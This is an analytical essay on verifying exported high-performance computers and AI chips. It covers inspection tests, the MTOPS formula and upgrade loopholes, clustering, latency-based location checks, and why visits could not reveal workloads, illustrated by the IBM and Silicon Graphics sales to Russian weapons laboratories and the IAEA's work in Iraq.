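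The next step is to check the chip's identity electronically. A serial number displayed by the holder's own software is not much better than a sticker, because the holder can alter the software. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips allow a stronger check. Each carries a secret key built into the silicon at the factory, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the inspector uses the certificate to verify the signature. A replica would fail this check because it lacks the key, and so would a recording of an earlier answer, because the number is new each time.

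The holder could still cheat by having a box in the warehouse relay the random number over the internet to the real chip in China and return its answer. An inspector on site can guard against this simply by disconnecting the network cables before the test and looking for any other link, which is an advantage over checking a chip's identity from a distance.

Finally, the inspector can run a benchmark, which means timing the machine on a fixed task. Linpack, which times a computer as it solves a large set of linear equations, has been used to benchmark supercomputers for decades. A server that has lost half its accelerators, or that contains older ones, will be slow. Exporters of HPCs now have to report a performance level, which the inspector can compare with the result. That figure is a theoretical peak, though, and a healthy machine will fall short of it, so the inspector would need to know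 the normal range for that model.

The table sets the tests against some ways of cheating. It follows from how the tests work and does not report any trials.

| What is in the room | Reading the label | Switching it on | Signed identity | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-working replica with a moved label | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cheaper working server with a moved label | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails if it is clearly slower |
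| Genuine server with some accelerators missing | Passes | Usually passes | Fails for the missing ones | Slow |
| Another server of the same model, borrowed, with a moved label | Passes | Passes | Fails if someone recorded which chips were exported | Passes |
| The exported server, used for forbidden work | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The licensing officer gave a diverted machine a 10 per cent chance of passing a visit. If the holder has prepared good replicas and the visitor reads only labels, the chance may be nearer 90 per cent (an invented figure, like hers). A favourable visit would then reduce the chance of diversion only from 10 per cent to 9.1. If a working test cut the chance of passing to 2 per cent, a favourable result would reduce the chance of diversion to about 0.2 per cent. Her estimate of misuse in place would barely change, at about 10.6 per cent.

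Testing whether a server works takes longer than reading its label, and AI servers come in much larger numbers than HPCs did. In a warehouse that should hold 1,000 servers, a single test exposes the fraud if every server is a replica. If 100 are replicas, an inspector who tests 22 at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten are replicas, he needs about 205 tests for the same chance. A sensible inspector would probably read all the labels, which is quick and shows whether any number on the list is missing or appears twice, and then test a sample that he has chosen himself.

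A signed identity check has practical difficulties. Servers packed in a warehouse have no suitable power or cooling, so the inspector would have to move a few of them to a place that does. If the servers are already in use, even an honest company may not want to interrupt its customers or let a foreign official connect a device to its equipment. The check also needs someone who can tell a failed signature from a fault such as a loose cable. None of this seems prohibitive for shipments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, though it would be hard to justify for every machine.

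The inspector could also ask, without any equipment, why a customer had paid so much for servers and left them in boxes. There may be an innocent reason, such as a data centre that is behind schedule, which the inspector can check by visiting the building site. Service records are another clue. Nvidia told CRN that it gives no service or support to diverted systems, so a customer who holds thousands of servers and never reports a fault might deserve a second visit.

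A signed identity can establish which machine is in the room only if someone recorded before shipment which chips went into which server. The report that HPC exporters file today has a field for the computers' serial numbers but none for those of the chips inside them. A manufacturer could keep a list of the chips in each server and give it to the inspectors before they travel.

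## Upgrades and moves after the visit

An inspector who has matched every chip in a server to the manufacturer's list knows what was there on the day of the visit. The holder can add processors to the machine or move it as soon as the next day. How long the inspector's findings stay accurate depends on how easily the holder can do either, and on whether anyone would notice.

### Machines built to grow

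Older supercomputers relied on a few custom-built processors. By the mid-1990s manufacturers were building many high-performance computers from ordinary commercial processors, sometimes hundreds of them. In one common design, the symmetric multiprocessor, the processors shared a single memory and sat on boards that plugged into the cabinet. In a massively parallel computer, each processor had its own memory and exchanged data with the others over a fast internal network. A customer with a small budget could buy a cabinet with half its slots empty and fill them later, which engineers called scalability. GAO noted in 1998 that owners of some machines could add processors without the vendor's help or even its knowledge.

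The MTOPS formula was meant to keep up with this growth. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the Commerce Department's control list, sets out the calculation in a version from about 2001. The manufacturer first works out how many millions of additions or multiplications each arithmetic unit can do per second and takes the faster of the two. It then multiplies that rate by 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96), where the word length is the number of bits in the numbers the unit handles. A 64-bit unit keeps its full rate and a 32-bit unit keeps two-thirds of it. The result is the unit's theoretical performance, or TP. Finally, the manufacturer ranks the units from fastest to slowest and combines them:

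MTOPS of the whole machine = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each C is a discount, because processors that work together lose some time to coordination. For units that share a memory, C is always 0.75. For units that do not, it depends on how many there are:

| Position of the unit in the ranking | Discount C without shared memory |
|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 |
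| 65th to 256th | 0.45 |
| Beyond the 256th | 0.30 |

These values are even lower if the links between units carry less than 20 megabytes a second, but the formula does not apply this reduction to the first dozen units if they are reasonably fast.

The Pentium III Xeon, an Intel server chip from 1999, ran at 550 million cycles a second. In each cycle its adder could complete two 32-bit additions and its multiplier two 32-bit multiplications, so each unit had a rate of 1,100 million operations a second and a TP of 1,100 × 2/3 ≈ 733. The chip's rating was therefore 733 + 0.75 × 733 ≈ 1,283 MTOPS. Each further chip sharing the same memory added two more units, both weighted by 0.75, or 1,100 MTOPS in total, so a machine with n chips was rated at about 183 + 1,100n. This agrees with the manufacturers' estimates that GAO published in November 1999, which were 2,383 for two chips, 4,584 for four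 and 8,983 for eight.

### The gap in the notices

In November 1998 a Defense Department study described how a buyer could upgrade a system without having to report the added processors. The buyer would notify the Commerce Department of a system rated below 7,000 MTOPS, the limit for unlicensed civilian sales to Tier 3, and later add processors each rated below 2,000. The second purchase would require no notice, because the rules that the Bureau of Export Administration (1998) introduced that February covered computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and a processor sold separately and rated at 1,283 fell below that range.

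Suppose the meteorological institute buys a server with four Xeons and room for four more. The notice gives 4,584 MTOPS, nobody objects within ten days, and the server arrives. The institute then orders and installs four more chips, which raises the rating to 8,983 MTOPS. A new machine of that speed would have needed a licence under the limit that stood until July 1999. Six chips would have kept the server just under that limit, at about 6,783 MTOPS, and the seventh put it over.

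The chips would not have been hard to buy. Exporters could sell processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian buyers in many Tier 3 countries, including China and Russia, and processors of any speed to such buyers in Israel or Saudi Arabia. GAO found that most of the other parts needed for four- and eight-processor computers were also uncontrolled. *Category 4* did cover circuit boards specially designed to be combined into a machine above the licensing limit, so the gap in controls was widest for ordinary chips in ordinary servers.

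The government later narrowed this gap for licensed machines. Commerce guidance on the BIS website in 2004 required a post-shipment report for upgrades exported under licence to Tier 3, as well as for whole computers. From 2006, a company applying for a licence to export upgrade parts to Tier 3 also had to submit a security safeguard plan. But most computers in Tier 3 had arrived without a licence, and an owner who upgraded with uncontrolled parts had no reason to apply for one.

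### What a visitor could see of an upgrade

Under their guidelines, visiting officials had to find out "if possible" whether anyone had upgraded the machine. The qualification was realistic, since adding boards inside the cabinet does not change its serial number. An official could ask the staff to open the door and count the boards, or to print the operating system's list of processors. Either would have taken a few minutes, but a holder who wanted to hide an upgrade could remove boards beforehand or edit the list.

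The larger problem was that the official had nothing to compare the count with. The exporter's report in 1998 did not give a performance level, so an official who counted eight processors could not tell from the report whether the machine had left the factory with four. Exporters must now report the performance level, which provides a baseline.

GAO asked the agencies whether any country of concern had illegally increased the power of an American computer, and they produced no evidence that one had. This is weak reassurance. Over the previous three years embassy staff had made 20 PSVs of digital computers, and special teams from Washington had made another 19 visits in 1997. Officials with no computer training would probably have missed an extra board even if they had looked directly at it.

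### Two remedies and the clusters that escaped them

GAO recommended that the government study two ways of closing the gap. Under the first, officials would rate each machine by the performance it could reach when fully expanded. The institute's server would have counted as 8,983 MTOPS from the start, however many chips it contained, and the institute would have needed a licence to buy it. Two of the researchers who wrote the Stanford University study behind the 1996 relaxation had suggested the same change in April 1998, arguing that it would end the worry about secret upgrades. The change would have burdened honest customers who bought a machine with room for more chips and never added them.

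The second remedy was to physically modify computers for Tier 3 so that nobody could expand them beyond the approved level. GAO did not specify how, but a manufacturer might have left out the connectors for extra boards. Checking for missing connectors would have been much easier for an inspector than counting processors. A skilled engineer might still have restored them, and the customer would have paid for a machine it could not repair or extend normally.

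Neither remedy touched clusters of separate computers. *Category 4* excluded computers connected by a local area network, the ordinary cabling of an office, from the combined rating. Imagine 100 processors, each a single unit with a TP of 500. Built into one massively parallel computer with fast links, they are rated at

500 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 36 × 0.45) ≈ 29,800 MTOPS.

If the same processors are in 100 desktop machines joined by office cabling, the law treats them as 100 separate computers of 500 MTOPS each, none of which is controlled. A cluster also has no designed maximum size, because its owner can always add another machine, so rating it at its largest possible size would be meaningless.

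In April 1998 scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, assembled a cluster called Avalon from 70 commercial processors in four days for $150,000. It reached 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the civilian limit for Tier 3. In March 2001 GAO told the Senate that anyone could reach about 70,000 MTOPS by clustering and that the control system had become ineffective.

Some experts thought the danger was smaller than these numbers suggest. At a meeting in October 1997, specialists from industry and government agreed that many important problems would run badly on networked workstations, no matter how much work went into the software. In many simulations of physical processes, for example, the parts of the calculation have to exchange results constantly, so processors on a slow network spend much of their time waiting. A cluster was therefore a good substitute for some controlled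 machines but a poor one for others, and the MTOPS rating could not reflect this difference. GAO also faulted the Defense Department for asserting, without supporting documents, that Tier 3 countries had the skill to cluster to any performance level.

The government replaced the MTOPS rating in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that the old formula treated cheap commodity systems as equal to vector computers, whose custom processors apply one operation to long lists of numbers at a time. The new measure counts only 64-bit arithmetic and gives vector processors a weight of 0.9 and all others 0.3. The control threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion real operations per second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion. When choosing this level, the bureau considered the Chinese commodity clusters already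 on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

Clustering meant that the exported computer could pass every test an inspector ran while working as part of a much larger system. The inspector would find the right serial number and the right number of processors. The network cable in the back would look like any other, and the machines it connected to might not be on any list.

### How long a sighting lasts

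Moving a machine is cruder than upgrading it and easier to detect, provided that somebody looks. Suppose that an official saw the real computer, not a replica, on the day of the visit, and that in every month afterwards there is a 1 per cent chance that the holder removes it for good. The chance that it is still there after n months is 0.99ⁿ, which comes to about 0.79 after two years. The rate is an assumption, since nobody has published a measured one, and the answer is sensitive to it:

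| Months since the sighting | 0.5% removed per month | 1% per month | 2% per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 36 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 60 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A second visit that finds the machine in place brings confidence back to 1, and the decline starts again. With a visit every twelve months and a 1 per cent rate, confidence never falls below 0.89. The visits also limit how long a removal can go unnoticed. If the holder removes the machine at a random time between yearly visits, the government learns of it after six months on average, compared with a year if it visits every two years. Six months is long enough to do a good deal of computing, and the Chinese military institute in Changsha had its diverted Sun computer for only about eight months.

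A repeat visit also provides evidence about the holder, which the simple formula leaves out. If half of all holders would never move a machine and the other half each have a 2 per cent chance of removing theirs every month, the chance that a given machine is still in place after two years is about 81 per cent. If officials then find it there, the chance that its holder is one who would never move it rises from 50 to about 62 per cent, and the chance that the machine will stay another two years is about 85 per cent. An inspectorate could therefore reasonably visit a long-standing holder with a clean record less often than a new customer.

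The risk probably also changes over time. A buyer who planned to divert a machine will do it soon after delivery, as Company-1 allegedly did with Super Micro's servers, and an early visit is the best guard against that. The risk probably rises again when the machine becomes obsolete. According to the Stanford study, once owners began replacing a model, about two years after its introduction, the original vendor might no longer know where the old machines had gone. An old supercomputer was still useful to someone who could not buy a new one, and by then the PSV was long over.

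Commerce did not have the staff to visit every machine even once. In China, under the June 1998 arrangement, the government would not permit a visit more than six months after a computer had arrived. At the assumed 1 per cent rate, a machine seen on the last permitted day would have a probability of about 0.58 of still being in place five years after its arrival.

### Tags that report where they are

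If confidence fades between visits, the obvious improvement is a device that reports continuously. In *Arms Proliferation Policy*, a RAND study for a presidential advisory board, Agmon, Bonomo and colleagues (1996) considered attaching electronic tags to exported goods with both civilian and military uses. A "smart" tag would find its position by GPS, encrypt it and send it to the United States through one of the satellite telephone networks then being built. Early devices of this kind were already monitoring nuclear materials.

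The tag could also record its past positions, which would show if someone had borrowed the machine and returned it. Agmon and colleagues thought some tags might also report what the tagged item was doing. A tag on a combat aircraft could show whether the pilot had practised the manoeuvres used to deliver nuclear weapons, and one on a computer-controlled machine tool could show whether it had cut parts resembling aircraft parts.

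They acknowledged several difficulties. The tagged objects would have to be physically large. Every seller of a technology would have to take part, or buyers would prefer untagged goods. The buyer would also have to cooperate, for instance by letting the tag transmit when a satellite passed overhead, though they proposed treating any attempt at concealment as a warning. They concluded that tagging should never be the sole means of oversight.

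A computer would have been hard to tag, though the study did not discuss this. Satellite signals penetrate buildings poorly, so a tag in a basement machine room would need an aerial outside, which the holder could cover or move. The tag would also report only its own position, so the holder could leave the tagged cabinet in place and take the processor boards elsewhere.

Detection was also useless unless somebody acted on it, and the study gave an example. In 1982 the United States and France agreed to sell China two advanced jet engines on condition that China fitted them to a British-made airliner within a year or returned them. China did neither, and although the breach was clear without a tag, the engines were never inspected.

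### Timing a chip's reply

The modern counterpart of the tag uses the chip itself instead of a satellite. A trusted server sends an AI accelerator the same kind of signed identity check that an inspector could run on site, and times the reply. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a fresh random number and receives the signed reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore. A cautious verifier would extend that to 750 kilometres, because signals travel 50% faster over radio links. Hainan, the nearest Chinese island province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be in China.

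Someone trying to cheat the timing test can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip appear farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. Relaying the question from a dummy in Malaysia to the real chip in Shenzhen adds at least about 25 milliseconds. To beat the test, the cheater would have to extract the secret key from the chip or corrupt the server that does the timing.

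A late reply proves much less. The chip may be far away, or the network may be congested or take a roundabout route, as real cables usually do. Computing the signature also takes time, and every unexplained millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius. In practice the method can separate countries that are far apart, if the verifier has a server near the declared site, but it works poorly near a border. A reply to a server in Hanoi after 4 milliseconds allows for any distance up to 400 kilometres, which includes the Chinese city of Nanning. The method cannot tell one building from another.

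Annual visits leave months in which a machine can disappear. A daily timing check shrinks that gap to a day, so it hardly matters how confidence declines between checks. The main problem becomes working out why a chip has stopped responding. It may have gone to China, but it may also be broken, in storage, or part of a system that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Verifiers would need a rule for how long a chip can go without responding before someone goes to look. The unresponsive chips would also give inspectors a better list of places to visit than they had in the 1990s.

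The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips before they went abroad. The bill did not specify a technique. It also required exporters to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification as a way to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

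Nvidia opposed any compulsory tracking or remote shut-off feature, but in December 2025 it confirmed it had built software that could help locate its chips. Customers can choose to install the software to monitor their own equipment. It can estimate a chip's position from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The company planned to offer it first for Blackwell, its newest generation at the time, which has better security features for proving a chip's identity. An honest cloud company can use the software to find missing equipment or reassure a regulator, but a smuggler will not install it. It therefore becomes a check on diversion only if sellers or governments make it a condition of sale and treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate.

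RAND's condition for tags, that all sellers take part, applies here too. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, which the regulator linked to American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor. If buyers come to believe that American chips report on them, some will turn to suppliers whose chips do not, though this is less of a risk while the alternatives are slower.

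Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip is doing. The signed reply contains the random number and proof of the chip's identity, so it is the same whether the chip is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. It also does not show who is using the chip, since an owner can rent out a machine without moving it.

Agmon and colleagues expected the location of some goods to give clues about their use. They reasoned that most civilian technologies become weapons only when combined, so a tagged sensor found beside a tagged guidance system, or at a missile test range, would point to a military purpose. This reasoning works for a sensor, which has to be inside the weapon to be useful to it. But a computer can simulate a warhead from an office block hundreds of kilometres from the nearest weapons laboratory, since only the results have to be sent there.

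## Workloads: why seeing the machine did not show what it computed

Officials at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, which ran large simulations themselves, told GAO in 1998 that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. They believed that the people who carried out PSVs could not determine its use, partly for lack of computer training. Other government officials agreed that a visit established only that the machine was physically there.

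GAO added that use could be verified, for example by reviewing the computer's internal data, but that this would be costly and intrusive and would require sophisticated analysis by experts. When Harold Johnson presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee that September, he acknowledged "some exceptions" to the rule that visits did not verify use. He also said that the review did not cover how China used the 77 machines it had bought since 1996, according to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999).

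The lack of training was probably the easiest of these problems to fix. A trained visitor could have asked for the list of jobs waiting to run, or why a small regional forecast needed so much memory. But even a computer scientist would still have faced three other difficulties, which came from how computers work and how officials arranged the visits.

### The same equations for a forecast and a blast

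A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and stores the density, velocity and energy of the air in each one. It then works out, over and over, how much mass, momentum and energy passes between neighbouring boxes in a short interval. In one dimension, and leaving out gravity, the equations are

∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = 0

∂(ρu)/∂t + ∂(ρu² + p)/∂x = 0

∂E/∂t + ∂((E + p)u)/∂x = 0

where ρ is density, u is velocity, p is pressure and E is energy per unit of volume. Each line states that something (mass, momentum, then energy) can move from place to place but cannot appear or vanish. A further formula, the equation of state, gives the pressure of a material from its density and energy.

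The three equations also describe the flow round a car, a blast wave crossing a street, and metal under such high pressure that it flows like a liquid, which is why weapons scientists call this part of their work hydrodynamics. To move from one problem to another, a programmer changes the equation of state, the starting conditions and the size of the boxes.

A weather forecast and a blast simulation can even need about the same amount of arithmetic. In a simple code, each time step has to be short enough that a sound wave cannot cross a whole grid box. With boxes 10 kilometres wide and sound travelling at 340 metres a second, a step can last about 29 seconds, so a one-day forecast takes about 2,900 steps. For a blast wave in a street, the boxes might be 10 centimetres wide and the fastest signal might travel at 1,000 metres a second, so a step lasts a ten-thousandth of a second and simulating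 three-tenths of a second takes 3,000 steps. If the two grids have the same number of boxes, the jobs fill the same amount of memory and take nearly the same time. An official reading the machine's activity display would have no reason to suspect one more than the other.

Complete programs do differ. A full weather model has routines for clouds and sunlight, and a nuclear weapons code has routines for nuclear reactions and radiation. An expert could soon tell them apart by reading the source code, the version of a program that people write and edit, but would need access to the files.

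The overlap covered many of the civilian purposes a buyer might declare. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) sorted applications by military relevance. Drug design and astronomy had little, while codebreaking had a great deal but was of little economic importance. Fields such as weather prediction, combustion, oil and gas exploration and the flow of air around vehicles fell in between, because they mattered mainly to the civilian economy but had an indirect military use. Goodman, Levin and colleagues also noted that earlier attempts at monitoring had suffered because applications were difficult to tell apart while they were running. Ivan Sofronov, a co-author, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory that bought American computers two years later.

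### What a finished job leaves behind

Work with nuclear material tends to leave physical evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report on its seventh inspection in Iraq in October 1991 described uranium enriched to 93 per cent that probably had not come from Iraq's own enrichment programme. The Iraqi authorities denied ever having acquired or produced such material, but the inspectors could keep investigating because they still had to explain where the uranium came from.

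A program leaves no lasting trace on the processor that ran it. When a job ends, the operating system gives its memory to the next job, and switching the machine off clears the memory. Simulating an explosion wears the circuits no differently than forecasting the weather. Only the files written to disk or tape remain, and the owner can copy, rename or erase them, or carry them out of the building.

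Inspectors could not count on arriving while a particular job was running, because visits depended on the host's consent and the host had time to prepare. GAO had the same problem when its own staff wanted to see computers abroad. China refused permission for one of three sites in Beijing, and Russia required so much notice that GAO ran out of time. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had never made a short-notice visit.

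A computer's users can stop work for a visit and lose very little time. Because computers crash, programmers usually make a long simulation save its state at intervals, so it can resume from the last saved point. If the meteorological institute paused its weapons work for two days around the agents' visit, it would lose about half a per cent of the year's computing time. A factory making weapons parts would find it much harder to hide its production line for two days and then carry on as before.

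If a forbidden job runs for eight hours every night, agents who visit during office hours will never see it running, however often they come. If they could arrive unannounced at a random hour, they would have a one in three chance of being there while it ran, but they would still have to recognise it.

### Reading the computer's files

GAO did not spell out what an examination of internal data would involve. Four kinds of record would be worth reading.

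| Record | What it could show | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting records | Who ran which program, when and for how long | What problem the program was solving |
| Program files | What kinds of physics the program can handle | Which problem anyone used it for, or what else the holder has removed |
| Input data | The object or region simulated, its materials and its starting conditions | Whether these are the inputs the machine normally works on |
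| Stored results | What a particular run produced | Anything about runs whose results are gone |

Accounting records are the easiest to collect because the operating system writes them automatically, and some export licences required the end user to keep usage logs. Many machines of this class ran Unix, which records the user, start time, processor time and command name of each finished program. The holder chooses the command name, so a blast simulation can be listed as "forecast". Goodman and colleagues thought such logs were very useful for getting a general idea of how a system was being used, but not sufficient to identify the higher-level problem that a program was solving.

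An inspector can learn more from program files, particularly if they include the source code, since programmers often leave explanatory comments in it. If the holder has only the compiled version, a long series of machine instructions, an expert may need weeks to reconstruct what it does. Even a program that the expert recognises at once may not show what the computer was used for. In the 1970s Lawrence Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories, developed a program called DYNA3D to study what happens to a bomb when it hits the ground. Car makers later used the program and its descendants to simulate crashes. An inspector who found it on a computer abroad would have learned that the owner was interested in collisions, but not whether the owner was studying bombs or cars.

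Input data come closest to revealing the purpose, because they describe the object being modelled. The same program might read a file describing a car door or one describing the casing of a warhead. A specialist could often tell the two apart by the shapes and materials, though a file may contain only unlabelled columns of numbers. Some suspicious materials also have innocent explanations, since a study of reactor safety, for example, needs data on uranium and plutonium.

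Stored results can be just as revealing, but they are easy to take away. A simulation grid of 300,000 boxes with five eight-byte numbers in each takes up 12 megabytes. A hundred snapshots come to 1.2 gigabytes, which would fit on a single tape cartridge of the mid-1990s. Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until the computer reuses the space, so a specialist may be able to recover it unless the holder has overwritten or replaced the disk.

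An examiner would learn most by comparing the records with one another. If the accounting records showed a program running for five hours every night, but neither the program nor its output was on the disk, the examiner would have good reason to ask the staff about it. The missing files alone would not show misuse, because people delete old work for ordinary reasons.

A file that plainly describes a warhead would prove that somebody had at least prepared a job to work on one. A clean disk would be much weaker evidence, and how weak would depend on whether the holder had had time to remove files. The licensing officer's invented figures can illustrate this. She put the chance of misuse in place at 10 per cent before an ordinary favourable visit and 10.5 per cent after it. Suppose experts would catch misuse nine times in ten if the holder had not prepared, but only once in ten if he had.

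| Share of misusing holders who clean up first | Chance that experts catch misuse | Chance of misuse after a favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.2% |
| Half | 50% | 5.8% |
| All | 10% | 10.0% |

If the site has enough warning, experts can learn hardly more than the two agents with their list of serial numbers. An informative visit therefore needs both short notice and expertise, and Commerce had neither.

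GAO had good reason to call the method costly and intrusive. If three experts (the team size is a guess) had spent a week on each of the 390 computers exported in the first year of the visits, the work would have taken about 25 people a full year, not counting travel or later analysis. Many of the machines stood in banks and telephone companies, and their files would have included customers' accounts and commercial plans that no bank would willingly show to a foreign government. The United States would hardly have let Chinese officials read an American bank's disks in return.

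Experts would also have recognised some kinds of weapons work more easily than others. People from the weapons laboratories could presumably recognise a nuclear simulation. But GAO had found that the government did not know how particular countries would use the computers for other weapons, so an examiner looking for that work would have had to find programs that nobody had described.

### Judging by the owner

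Since officials could not see what a machine was computing, they judged by the circumstances, above all by who owned it. Such evidence could lead to a guilty plea, as it did from the company in each of the two best-known Russian cases. Neither plea depended on what anyone had seen the computers doing.

Arzamas-16, in the city of Sarov, was one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories. According to a Justice Department statement in USIS's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), IBM's Russian subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, began negotiating with the laboratory's agent in early 1995, and in February 1996 IBM asked the Commerce Department for permission to sell the laboratory one large computer. IBM planned to ship from Germany, so it also needed a German licence, but in May the German government said that it would not approve the sale.

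The subsidiary had meanwhile begun talks with an affiliate of the agent about a network of smaller computers joined by a fast switch. It arranged for the laboratory's staff to see such a network at a Japanese government facility. In September the subsidiary sold the affiliate 16 computers and two switches for about $1.5 million, knowing where they were going and without applying for a licence. They arrived by truck in early October. Around mid-October, the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not license the single large machine at that time. A seventeenth computer, worth about $600,000 with its accessories, left the Netherlands for Sarov in February 1997.

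In July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts. The court imposed the maximum criminal fine, $8.5 million, and the Commerce Department added a civil penalty of $171,000. The company admitted that it had reason to believe the laboratory would use the computers, directly or indirectly, in work on nuclear explosive devices. Its knowledge of the laboratory's work was enough under the law, so prosecutors did not have to show that any of the 17 machines had ever run a weapons program.

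Miller (1998) reported in the *Washington Post* that IBM's Moscow office had told headquarters the computers were for oil-field research. The story was well chosen because oil exploration, one of the fields in the middle group that Goodman and colleagues had described, was civilian and needed heavy computing. A visitor to an oil institute might well have believed it, but at Arzamas-16 the buyer's name showed that it was false.

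Finding these 16 computers did not require a visit. An IBM employee had helped install them, which is better evidence of possession than most PSVs could provide. The United States asked Russia to cooperate in an inquiry, but a State Department spokesman confirmed in March 1998 that the attempt "did not succeed", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Rejects Call for Supercomputer Inquiry* (1998).

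The best public evidence of use came from Russian officials. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reported that Viktor Mikhailov, then the minister of atomic energy, said in January 1997 that Russia intended to use the computers to assure the safety and reliability of its nuclear arsenal. His ministry also said the United States had promised it access to such machines in return for signing the nuclear test ban treaty, according to Physics Today (1998). American officials denied this, but the ministry's argument only makes sense if the computers were meant to help replace tests. Mikhailov was unusually frank about the intended use, but his statement is not a record of what the machines went on to compute.

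The second laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, bought four computers from Silicon Graphics, a Californian manufacturer, in 1996. The following February, Silicon Graphics (1997) said the buyer had declared three uses: modelling the spread of radioactive pollution in water, modelling the atmosphere, and research on the safety of nuclear power stations. The company had therefore believed it needed no licence. Its chairman, Edward McCracken, admitted "errors in judgment" in not asking the right questions before the sale.

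The declared uses were plausible. The region has serious radioactive pollution from a nearby plutonium works. All three uses involve simulating flows, and reactor research shares some of its nuclear physics with weapons research. An inspector at Chelyabinsk-70 could have watched a genuine demonstration of groundwater moving through rock, and the same scientists could have used the same computer that evening for work on a warhead.

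The company could have learned more directly what sort of customer it had from a guide to the Russian laboratories. The guide gave Chelyabinsk-70's product line as the "development of nuclear weapons", listed hydrodynamics and mathematical modelling among the laboratory's skills, and had only "N\A" under civilian products, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Selling US Supercomputers*. An export manager at Hewlett-Packard, a competitor, said of the sale, "For that type of buyer, we would file an application" (Risk Report's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*).

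Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties. It also agreed not to do repairs or maintenance for any nuclear or military end user in Russia for three years without written consent from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's announcement says that the laboratory researches, develops, tests and maintains nuclear devices, but it does not describe anything the four computers did there.

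The rules sensibly made the buyer's identity decisive. This avoided a factual question that the government could not answer and gave exporters a test they could apply before shipping. A visit could hardly have changed the assessment of a known weapons laboratory anyway. If the licensing officer thought that such a buyer had a 90 per cent chance of doing forbidden work, and that a visitor would have a 95 per cent chance of missing it, a favourable visit would lower her estimate only to 89.5 per cent.

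A buyer's identity is a much less reliable guide to how it will use the machine when the buyer is not on anybody's list. The meteorological institute is a real weather service, and its name would reassure any exporter. Identity can also make a legitimate purchase look suspicious, since a weapons laboratory may sincerely want to study polluted groundwater. Officials who refuse every sale to the laboratory will sometimes stop harmless research, which they may consider acceptable.

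The level of security, the other indirect sign in the inspectors' guidelines, was least useful where they most needed help. Arzamas-16 was already known for weapons work, so seeing fences and guards there would have added nothing. An institute that does weapons work at night on an ordinary computer does not need extra guards, because the work looks like everything else it does, and new guards might attract attention.

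The dispute over the IBM machines also ended without establishing how they had been used. On 30 September 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced an agreement with the Russian ministry under which 16 computers had moved from the weapons laboratories in Sarov to a civilian "open computing center". Goodman and colleagues had recommended something similar five years earlier. They argued that sensitive military work was less likely on a machine that Russians and foreigners used together, and they proposed a supervising commission that included the researchers, who would understand the programs. A colleague who uses the same computer every week is much better able to notice odd jobs than an agent who visits once. The agreement came almost three years after the 16 machines were delivered, and moving them could not reveal what they had computed in the meantime.

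### Iraq's own documents

Inspectors have relied mainly on documents to establish that weapons calculations were done in at least one country, Iraq. After the Gulf War, United Nations Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 required Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapons-usable material and components and made the IAEA responsible for inspections. Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* recounts that the agency had to send its first team almost immediately and without a budget for the work.

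The breakthrough came during the sixth and seventh inspections, between 22 September and 22 October 1991, when the teams obtained a large cache of Iraqi documents. The IAEA's 1997 consolidated report, in the English text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes the cache as "of immense assistance" in uncovering the secret programme. According to the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998*, Iraqi authorities held inspectors in a car park for three days because the inspectors refused to hand over documents they had found. The inspectors eventually left with the documents intact.

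The papers included secret progress reports. The seventh team questioned Iraqi officials about weapon design, and the eighth team received further answers that November. The eighth team's report, IAEA (1991), lists the main subjects of those questions: the design and testing of the initiator, which starts the chain reaction; X-ray equipment; the theoretical calculations and design options the Iraqis had studied; and the energy a weapon would release. The answers were vague and general, but the inspectors no longer had to ask whether anyone had done such calculations, because they had the programme's own account of its work.

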